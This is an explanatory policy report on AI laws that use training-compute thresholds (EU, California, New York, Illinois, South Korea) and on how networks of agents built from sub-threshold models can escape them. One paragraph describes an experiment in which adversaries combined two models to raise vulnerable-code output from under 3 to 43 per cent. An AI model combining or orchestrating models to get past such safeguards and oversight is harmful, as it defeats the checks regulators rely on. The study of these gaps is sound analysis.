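# AI rules keyed to single models, and capability spread across networks of agents

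## Models, systems and networks of agents

Most government rules for the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) focus on the trained model and the company that develops it. A common way to identify the models that deserve attention is by the amount of computation used to train them. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. However, people rarely use a model on its own. They use products that combine a model with other software, and some of those products contain several models that pass work to one another, perhaps each from a different company. Such a combination may be able to do things that none of its parts can do, and rules written for the parts may then not cover it.

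The field has no settled definitions of "AI model" and "AI system", which matters when legal duties depend on those terms. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 definitions from governments, standards bodies and other institutions. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model". They traced most of the official definitions to the OECD, whose own use of "model" broadened between 2019 and 2024 from a representation of the outside world to almost anything that turns inputs into outputs. Courts have already had to distinguish models from systems. In a Chinese case over the chatbot application AlienChat, the court convicted the application's developers of producing obscene material because the software they had put around the model, rather than the model itself, had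 elicited the material.

### The model and its training compute

Sun and colleagues propose that, for today's neural networks, a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture. The parameters are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts. The architecture specifies exactly how those numbers turn an input into an output. Under this definition, much of what shapes a chatbot's behaviour lies outside the model, including the instructions a company places before every conversation, the database the product searches, and the setting that controls how random the answers are.

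Some large models are awkward to classify because they are a "mixture of experts", in which a routing mechanism sends each piece of input to a few of many sub-networks, the "experts". Sun and colleagues count the whole as one model because the experts and the router produce a single result together and are not designed to operate separately. By the same test, models that can each do a job on their own count as separate, however closely they work together.

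Developers make a model in two broad stages. In pre-training, they expose it to an enormous body of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In post-training, they refine it with smaller, more carefully chosen datasets and with rewards for good outputs. Running the finished model is called inference.

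Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximation that engineers commonly use for language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training run. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the model forwards to produce a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. One of the Commission's worked examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about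 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The formula suits "dense" models, in which every parameter is used to process every token. Where it does not fit, a developer can estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours, on chips with a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations a second running at half that speed, used about 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission asks only that an estimate be accurate to within 30 per cent.

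This number combines model size with quantity of data, so a small model can outrank a larger one. Another of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and its total of 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP exceeds that of the 3.8-billion-parameter model. The number is also fixed by the end of training, because the formula excludes inference compute, the arithmetic done each time somebody runs the model. C is the same whether a company runs one copy for a minute or ten thousand copies for a year.

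### From model to agent network

An AI system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the settings and other components that connect them into something a person can use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes OpenAI's GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system, which combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, web access and content processing.

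A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it do more than answer once. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of connecting an AI system to a calculator, which improves its arithmetic. Suppose a user asks for a company's revenue last year. The scaffold sends the model the request along with a list of available tools. The model outputs text that names a tool, such as web search, and the words to search for. The scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model outputs an answer instead of another tool request. None of this changes the model's parameters, so improving a scaffold does not increase training compute.

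A model that works towards a goal over several steps inside such a loop is an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan, carry out tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. The definition includes delegating tasks to other agents as a typical action. EU law has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk says an agent is typically an AI system that contains at least one general-purpose model, but concedes that it is difficult to be more precise because people use the word for different kinds of artefact.

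*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls it a strong and unsubstantiated assumption that testing a bare model shows how an agent built on it will behave. A model in a scaffold receives far longer and more complicated inputs than a model answering test questions, and its outputs trigger actions.

An orchestrator is a program that divides a task too large or too varied for one agent, sends the pieces to several agents and combines the results. It may itself be an agent. Writers also use the word for the company that runs the program. This ambiguity is tolerable in engineering but not in law, because only a person or an organisation can owe a duty.

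Agents that pass work to one another form an agent network, whoever operates them. They need not share an owner. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives AI systems a standard way to connect to outside data and tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol does something similar for agents that deal with other agents. Both, as Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, points out, allow coordination across the boundaries between providers. (Her brief, from 2026, comes from the Mila institute in Quebec; she also works on responsible AI at Microsoft.)

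### The patchwork hypothesis

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, December 2025, revised May 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system able to perform any task that humans can routinely perform. Its "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that general capability may first appear in a group of agents that have complementary skills and route each task to whichever member handles it best, though no single agent is general. According to the paper, most safety research assumes that AGI would first appear as one system from one developer, who could then test it and add safeguards.

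Several arguments support the idea. Current models have uneven skills, so the same model may reason well about a hard scientific problem and then fail at something trivial. Scaffolds add to this unevenness. A scaffold that helps in one field often makes an agent less capable in others, so a population of agents with different scaffolds tends to specialise. The most capable model is also an expensive way to do routine work, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, which increases demand for software that sends each job to a suitable model. Tomašev and colleagues add that agents may coordinate more easily than people do, because they can exchange information very fast, may be copies of the same model, and can all deal directly with one coordinator, without layers of management.

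The collective could resemble a firm, with a common purpose and a division of labour, or a market, in which each agent pursues its own task and prices coordinate the work. Eric Drexler had already argued in 2019 that superintelligent capabilities were more likely to come from many bounded AI services than from a single agent. On this account, general capability will arrive late if connecting agents remains costly and difficult, because the network will stay sparse.

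A network's capability might grow slowly, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, if somebody introduces an orchestrating program that is much better at distributing tasks. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) models the sudden case mathematically. In the model, an operator can push a group of agents into coordinated behaviour by improving only the routing and the channels between them. Tests of each agent would not detect the change, because the agents themselves stay the same. The number of distinct roles a group can sustain also depends on how capable its members are, so crude agents can manage a coder and a reviewer, but not an organisation. These results are theoretical and do not measure deployed systems.

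Tomašev and colleagues state that their framework, which includes market-based safeguards for agents, concerns a large, integrated network that does not yet exist, and they conclude only that AGI "may" emerge from such a network. The regulatory problem is less speculative because it does not depend on AGI. A group of agents might acquire one hazardous skill that its members lack individually, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, while remaining poor at most other things.

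### One example in three forms

Tomašev and colleagues use a financial analysis to illustrate how agents might divide labour. Agent A coordinates the work and asks Agent B, which can search the web, for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts revenue, net income and similar figures from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures to calculate trends. Agent A then writes the summary. They conclude that the group can do financial analysis although no single agent in it can. This is weak evidence, because the example is an illustration rather than an experiment, and one capable agent with all three tools could probably produce a decent report today. The example is still useful because a more dangerous task would have the same structure.

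Suppose four agents each run on a different model, and each model has 50 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Training each model took about 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold. The four together took 1.2 × 10^25, which is over it. If all four agents instead run on copies of one of these models, with different scaffolds, the total is 3 × 10^24, and it would be the same with four hundred agents because the model is trained only once. The group might do the same work in either case, so adding up the training compute would not be a reliable guide to what it can do.

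The four agents can also belong to one party or to many. In a *single-operator system*, an investment bank sets up and runs all four. The bank may not have trained any of the models, but it chooses the agents, can read every message between them and can test the whole system before anyone relies on it. According to Nugteren, many products already have this form, with one provider's software handing document processing to smaller models that users don't see.

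In a *contracted chain*, the bank keeps Agent A and buys the rest from three suppliers, one each for search, document reading and code execution. Contracts set out who delivers what. The bank sees what it sends out and what comes back, but may not know how the supplier of Agent C built it or whether the supplier recently replaced the underlying model. The suppliers may not know how the bank uses the combined results. Another company may have trained the model each supplier uses.

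The *open network* has no such list of members. When Agent A needs help, it looks in a public directory, finds a search agent that belongs to a stranger and pays it a small fee. That agent passes part of the job to another agent, which the bank never hears about. The next report, an hour later, may use entirely different agents. Somebody still runs Agent A and wanted the report, but nobody designed the group or is in charge of it. In a busier network, Agent A might itself be working for another agent.

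### The question for regulators

If every model falls below the trigger, or if each is assessed alone, who must assess what they do together?

The two halves of the condition describe different failures. In the first, each model is trained with too little compute to trigger the heavier duties, so no provider owes them. In the second, the providers may owe those duties and carry them out conscientiously, but nobody examines the combination of models. Lowering the compute threshold would help only with the first failure.

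An experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, which Nugteren cites, gives some evidence of the second failure. They combined two models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, and the pair produced vulnerable software in 43 per cent of cases, against under 3 per cent for either model alone. They studied adversaries who combine models on purpose, so the experiment does not prove that harm arises by itself when agents interact. It does show that a pair of models can score high even when each model scores low alone. Nugteren's own concern is the many narrow agents that attract few duties under the EU Act but may together create risks that "no individual provider is obligated to assess or mitigate".

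A duty to assess must specify who is responsible and what event triggers the assessment. Both are easy to identify for a single model, because a developer trains it and then releases it. The bank that runs all four agents is an equally obvious candidate for responsibility, but the trigger is less clear when it can rewrite the orchestrating program in an afternoon without training anything. In the contracted chain, knowledge is split between the bank, which knows the system's purpose, and the suppliers, which know its parts. The open network may have neither a responsible party nor a trigger, because its membership changes from one task to the next and, as Tomašev and colleagues warn, general capability could build up in it without a clear point at which it emerges.

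## How training compute brings a model under the rules

Governments began to use training compute as a legal trigger in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order required companies to notify the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but three American states have put the 10^26 threshold into their own laws, including the wording "integer or floating-point operations", and South Korea uses it too. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower.

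### The European Union's two tiers

The AI Act divides general-purpose models into an ordinary tier and a tier for models with systemic risk. Its definition of a general-purpose model refers to "significant generality" and the ability to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but sets no numerical threshold. This gives developers little help in deciding whether their models qualify, so the European Commission added an indicative test in its July 2025 guidelines. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. An earlier draft had suggested 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick.

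On this test, the model with 600 million parameters described in the previous section (1.3 × 10^23 FLOP) is a general-purpose model, and the one with 3.8 billion (7.5 × 10^22) probably isn't. Compute isn't the only criterion, because a model that only transcribes speech is too narrow to be general-purpose, however long its developer trained it. A smaller or more efficient variant of a larger model still counts as general-purpose if the larger one met the test, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

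Providers in the ordinary tier must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. These duties are mostly paperwork, and only providers in the upper tier must check their models for dangers.

Under Article 51, a model enters that tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators can establish with benchmarks and other technical tools, or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, according to the text amended to July 2026 on the Commission's *Article 51* page. The 10^25 presumption concerns the first condition, and a provider can try to rebut it. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the tier as covering the most advanced models of the day and others with an equivalent impact,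 and 10^25 as an initial threshold for capturing them. Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, but it was still 10^25 in July 2026.

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or after it learns that the model will, which may happen before training ends. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, cites the Act's reasoning that developers allocate computing resources well in advance, so they should know beforehand that a model will meet the threshold. The provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk, but it must base this on the model's capabilities, and the Commission can reject the argument.

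Under Article 55, the provider of a model in the upper tier must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from intruders.

A model below 10^25 can still enter the upper tier, because the Commission can designate it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider:

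- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or the cost, time or energy of training
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on benchmarks, along with its adaptability, its autonomy and the tools it has access to
- its reach among businesses, with a high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the Union
- the number of registered end users

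The mention of tools allows the Commission to consider what a model can do inside a scaffold, but each designation still applies to one model. To deal with a group of agents that run on different models, the Commission would have to designate the models one by one and justify each decision by that model's own capabilities or impact. It could probably do this for a small model that thousands of companies had built into their products, but it would find it much harder for several obscure models that can do something dangerous only in combination.

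### What counts as training, and who counts as the provider

The Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for a model's training. According to its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, this includes pre-training, fine-tuning, the generation of synthetic data and other work meant to improve the model before release. Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produces for use in training. Producing it is inference, so some inference compute counts toward the EU total, but only when its purpose is to train a model. The compute that customers use after release never counts.

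The rules also have to settle when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold spares thousands of small businesses that fine-tune models from duties they could not carry out, but still covers a company that takes a modest model and trains it much further. The new provider's duties relate only to the modification, so it has to document, for example, what it changed and the new data it used, but not the original training. If the original model was in the upper tier, the new provider also takes on the duties of that tier.

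Suppose a model has 30 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens, which took 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. By the formula in the previous section, another company would have to train the model on more than 3.3 trillion further tokens to reach a third of that, or 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that many tokens. If the company can't find out how much compute the original training used, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't.

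Under the one-third rule, a company that only builds a scaffold does not count as modifying the model, even if it gives the model new tools, a long memory and seven other models to work with. The company may still have duties as the provider of an AI system under a separate part of the Act.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an ambitious bill on frontier models, in 2024. He signed its successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It is "much narrower", in the words of a California State Assembly committee analysis, and relies mainly on transparency.

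SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". If the developer and its affiliates had combined revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties.

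Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing such risks, summarise its risk assessments, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from its own internal use of its models. The penalty clause, which allows up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers.

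The heavier duties apply only to a company that meets both conditions. A start-up with no revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations has only the lighter duties. A company with revenues of $100 billion that runs a network of models, each trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, has neither set of duties. The revenue condition is quite different from the proposals to regulate AI companies instead of models, since it only separates companies that the law already covers because of a model they trained.

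SB 53 and the EU guidelines also treat companies that modify existing models differently. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. On a natural reading, the company must use more than 10^26 operations itself. Suppose one company trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and a second company trains it further with 6 × 10^25. The second company becomes a provider in the EU because it has used more than a third of the original compute, but it does not become a frontier developer in California.

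The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the law further. It covers only single incidents "involving a frontier model" that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack on that scale by a group of smaller models, with no frontier model among them, would fall outside the definition. Harm that a frontier model causes together with other software is also excluded if the frontier model "did not materially contribute". The whistleblower provisions are a little broader. They protect certain employees who report dangers from any foundation model, including one trained with less than 10^26 operations, but only if their employer is a frontier developer.

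In their findings, the legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". For now, the law encourages developers to report critical safety incidents with smaller models but does not require it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also used 10^26 operations but at first required that the compute cost more than $100 million. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes two further provisions that have since disappeared. The act covered a smaller model made by "distillation" (using a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities) if the larger one was a frontier model and the compute for the smaller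 one cost more than $5 million. It also defined a "large developer" both by whether it had trained a frontier model and by its total spending on compute, with a threshold of $100 million. This spending test was the closest any of these laws came to adding models together, though it added dollars instead of operations.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul thought the act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it close to California's. Under the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and no longer includes the distillation rule. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and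 large developers must also file a disclosure statement and help pay for the office that supervises them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Senate Bill 8828 also defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so several companies that jointly trained one frontier model could count as a single developer. A group that trained only smaller models would not qualify, because at least one of its models must have passed 10^26. Davis Wright Tremaine advises that companies which only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. On that reading, a company whose entire business is orchestrating other developers' models would not be one either.

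Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*. The compute and revenue thresholds in the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, match those in the other two states. The law mainly adds a requirement that large frontier developers commission an independent audit every year from an auditor with no financial interest in them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm regards the three laws as a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models will operate in those states.

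The federal government may yet displace these state laws. An executive order from President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and his later policy framework calls for the pre-emption of state laws, including those on AI development. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considered New York's and California's laws prime targets. But an executive order does not repeal a state statute, and no act of Congress appears to have displaced these laws by October 2026. SB 53 itself provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

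### South Korea, and the laws side by side

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its safety duties apply to AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches 10^26 FLOP, a threshold set by presidential decree. The decree adds two conditions that are harder to measure: the system must use state-of-the-art technology, and its risks must be able to seriously and widely affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents.

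The Korean rule applies to AI "systems", whereas the American and European triggers refer to models. The natural way to apply it is still to count the compute used to train the model at the centre of the product. The wording leaves room to argue that the training compute of a system made from several models is the sum of theirs, but the law does not say so.

| Rule | Number | What counts | Who owes duties | Main duties | Is inference, or the compute of several models, added? |
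|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, ordinary tier | 10^23 FLOP (indicative), plus the ability to generate language, images or video | Training of the model | Its provider | Documentation, information for companies that build on it, copyright policy, training summary | No |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP (rebuttable), or designation at any level | Pre-training, fine-tuning, synthetic data | Its provider, or a modifier who uses over a third of the original compute | The above, plus evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Inference only if it serves training. Separate models are not added |
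| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations. Heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Original training and later modifications | Whoever trained the model | Transparency and incident reports. Large developers: risk framework and assessments | Inference only as part of training. Separate models are not added |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | Similar to California, with 72-hour reports and a disclosure statement | Same as California |
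| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | Similar to New York, with yearly audits from 2028 | Same as California |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, plus two conditions on technology and impact | Cumulative training compute | The AI business operator | Risk assessment and reduction, incident monitoring | Inference after release is not counted. No rule on adding models |

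The words "as part of training" in the last column refer to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and receives rewards for the good ones. Producing those outputs is inference, but it is also part of training, so developers in the three states should presumably count the compute it uses.

### Eight models below the threshold

Consider eight models, each with 30 billion parameters and each trained on 10 trillion tokens. Training one of them takes

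6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

and training all eight takes 1.44 × 10^25. Each model is well above the EU's indicative 10^23, so its provider has the ordinary duties. Each is also at only 18 per cent of the systemic-risk threshold, and none meets the presumption, although the total is 44 per cent above it. If one developer had used the same total to train the eight together as experts inside a single mixture-of-experts model, the presumption would apply. In the American states even the total would be too small, at about a seventh of 10^26.

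Eight such models are less capable than one model trained with 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP, partly because the eight mostly learn the same things. There is therefore a reason not to add their training compute together. Each model has to learn grammar, arithmetic and common facts, probably from much the same web pages. A developer with the whole budget could instead train one model with about 85 billion parameters on about 28 trillion tokens. That model would learn the basics once and have capacity left for rarer and more difficult material.

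Researchers at DeepMind provided a way to estimate the difference. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models and fitted an equation to their average error in predicting the next token:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / P^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the error, and P and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. The 1.69 is error that no amount of training removes, because text is not fully predictable. L is about 1.90 for each of the eight smaller models and about 1.84 for the single larger one, so the removable error is more than a quarter lower in the larger model, at 0.15 compared with 0.21. Running eight of the smaller models side by side does not reduce the error of any of them. Other researchers have disputed the fitted constants, and prediction error is only loosely related to what a model can do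 for a user, so these figures show the direction of the effect better than its size.

The parts of a single model also work together much more closely than separate models do. They exchange large amounts of numerical information for every token, and training adjusts them all together for the same result. Separate models usually exchange finished text. If a problem requires considering many details at once, dividing it among eight models may lose a connection needed to solve it.

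The total training compute of a group of models can understate what the group can do as well as overstate it. Eight specialized models with good tools, a well-designed orchestrating program and thousands of attempts at a problem may succeed where one larger model, answering once, fails.

Some proposals would add the training compute of several models together, and such a rule would also have to specify whether to count shared training once or once per model. Suppose that the eight models are all fine-tuned versions of one base model, and that each round of fine-tuning used 1 per cent of the base model's training compute. The cumulative figure for each version is about 1.82 × 10^24 FLOP, and the eight figures add up to 1.45 × 10^25. But the developers used only about 1.94 × 10^24, less than a seventh of that total, because they trained the base model only once.

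### Is compute a good first filter?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, makes the fullest case for using compute to decide which models to regulate. It argues that more compute generally produces more capable models, which can generally do more harm. Regulators can test directly for harmful capabilities only once a model exists, but a developer can calculate compute before training begins, so both know early on whether the rules will apply. Outsiders can check the figure, at least roughly, from the number of chips and the time they ran. Cutting compute to stay below a threshold usually results in a worse model, which discourages evasion. Since large training runs are very expensive, a high threshold spares small companies and universities.

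Heim and Koessler want regulators to use training compute as an initial filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. They think evaluations of what those models can do should then determine which precautions are necessary, and they do not claim that compute itself measures risk. The EU's upper tier roughly follows this design, because passing 10^25 FLOP leads to evaluation and a provider can contest the classification.

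Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to base rules on a compute threshold. Small models regularly outperform much larger ones from a few years before, thanks to better data and training methods. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it tools or letting it reason at length, with little or no extra training. She finds no good justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and objects that one model's FLOP count does not capture the risk of the system around it. Newsom raised a similar worry when he vetoed SB 1047, though he signed a law with the same compute threshold a year later. He wrote in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law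 aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security.

Heim and Koessler accept many of the facts behind Hooker's objection but reply that an imprecise filter can still be useful, especially if regulators update it. Better training methods also help the developers with the most compute, so new and poorly understood capabilities should still tend to appear first in the largest models. On this view, a threshold gives society some warning before the same capabilities can be achieved with less compute.

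If a compute threshold catches a harmless model, the evaluation that follows can correct the mistake, but a dangerous model that falls below the threshold gets no such evaluation. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 floating-point operations, though somebody has to notice the model first. The three American states have no equivalent power, and the only remedy in their laws is changing the definition.

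Hooker suggests moving thresholds, which would always cover a certain share of the most compute-intensive models, and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk. A moving threshold would keep the workload manageable. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. However, it would not solve the problem of smaller models, because the threshold would rise as the largest models grew, and former frontier models would drop out of the rules with their capabilities intact. An index could keep them in, but a developer might not know until after training whether its model was covered.

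Every year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it still covers models at the frontier. The department must favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training begins. These conditions favour training compute, which meets all three better than any capability test does.

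The case for compute is much weaker for a group of models, though. Heim and Koessler's point about timing depends on there being a training run to plan for, and a company that assembles existing models doesn't need one. Their point about evasion depends on a smaller training budget meaning a less capable product. That is generally true of a single model, but a company that combines several models may recover some of the lost capability through orchestration without getting closer to the threshold.

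## How capable models below the threshold have become

A compute threshold stays fixed, but over time developers get more capability out of the same amount of compute. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth as much. V3 nevertheless scores 133 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, compared with 126 for GPT-4.

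### Why the same compute buys more

Some of the improvement comes from better designs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needs much less compute than the LSTM, an older kind of network, and its advantage grows with scale. In experiments described in an Epoch AI newsletter, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. According to the newsletter, better data is at least as important. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages, but they now filter the text heavily, add synthetic text, and choose material that resembles the tasks they want the model to do.

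Distillation also saves compute, because the smaller model (the "student") learns to imitate answers that the larger one (the "teacher") has already produced. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities and took 3 per cent as much compute to train. Estimates of a student's training compute usually exclude the compute used to train its teacher.

Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The teacher then generates a trillion tokens of training text. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes another 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a student model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the EU's cumulative count, the student's developer adds the compute used to generate the synthetic text, for a total of 2.2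 × 10^24 FLOP, or 22 per cent of the threshold. The AI Act's recitals mention generating synthetic data but not training the model that generates it, so the teacher's 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP apparently does not count towards the total. New York's repealed distillation rule would have covered some students of this kind.

Distillation mostly helps developers who are behind the leaders. It lets them reach an existing level of capability cheaply, but someone has to train a large model to that level first.

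Developers can get further gains from post-training. DeepSeek turned V3 into a reasoning model, R1, by training it to work through a problem at length before answering. By Epoch's estimates, the May 2025 version of R1 took 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP in total to train and scores 142, while V3.2, from December 2025, took 4.2 × 10^24 and scores 146. V3.2 scores about 13 points higher than V3, released a year earlier, with only 27 per cent more training compute. A reasoning model produces far more text for each answer, so part of that gain depends on inference compute, which the thresholds leave out.

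### How fast the compute requirement falls

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. They first placed 179 models on a single scale, using 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. (Epoch's index uses the same method with different units.) They then assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

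capability = k × ln(F) + b

Here F is the training compute, k is the amount of capability that extra compute brings, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Comparing models within three families of Meta's Llama models separates k from b, because the models in a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, the calculated value of b for the most capable models of each period rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

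This result depends heavily on k. The two older Llama families give factors of 5 and 4 a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why. With statistical uncertainty included, their range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9. They left distilled models out of the data, so their figures may understate how fast a model trained on a stronger model's outputs can catch up.

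*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher estimate using a simpler method. For each level of capability, the author picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them to see how fast the compute requirement fell. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average that gave some levels more weight, based on the author's judgement, was about 60-fold. The author expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

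Lines like these rest on a handful of models, so one odd pair can distort them. The Epoch AI newsletter gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is an improvement of 5^12, or more than 240 million times. More likely, xAI had used an unusually large amount of compute for the result it got. High scores may also reflect training aimed at the benchmarks, which would inflate every estimate here.

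The newsletter's best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, lists three lower estimates, each a factor of about 3 to 4 a year, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The best known of the three covers only pre-training from 2012 to 2023, so it misses the gains from reasoning models.

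If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, a tenfold fall takes ln(10) / ln(r) years:

- at 3 times a year, about 2.1 years
- at 6 times, about 1.3 years
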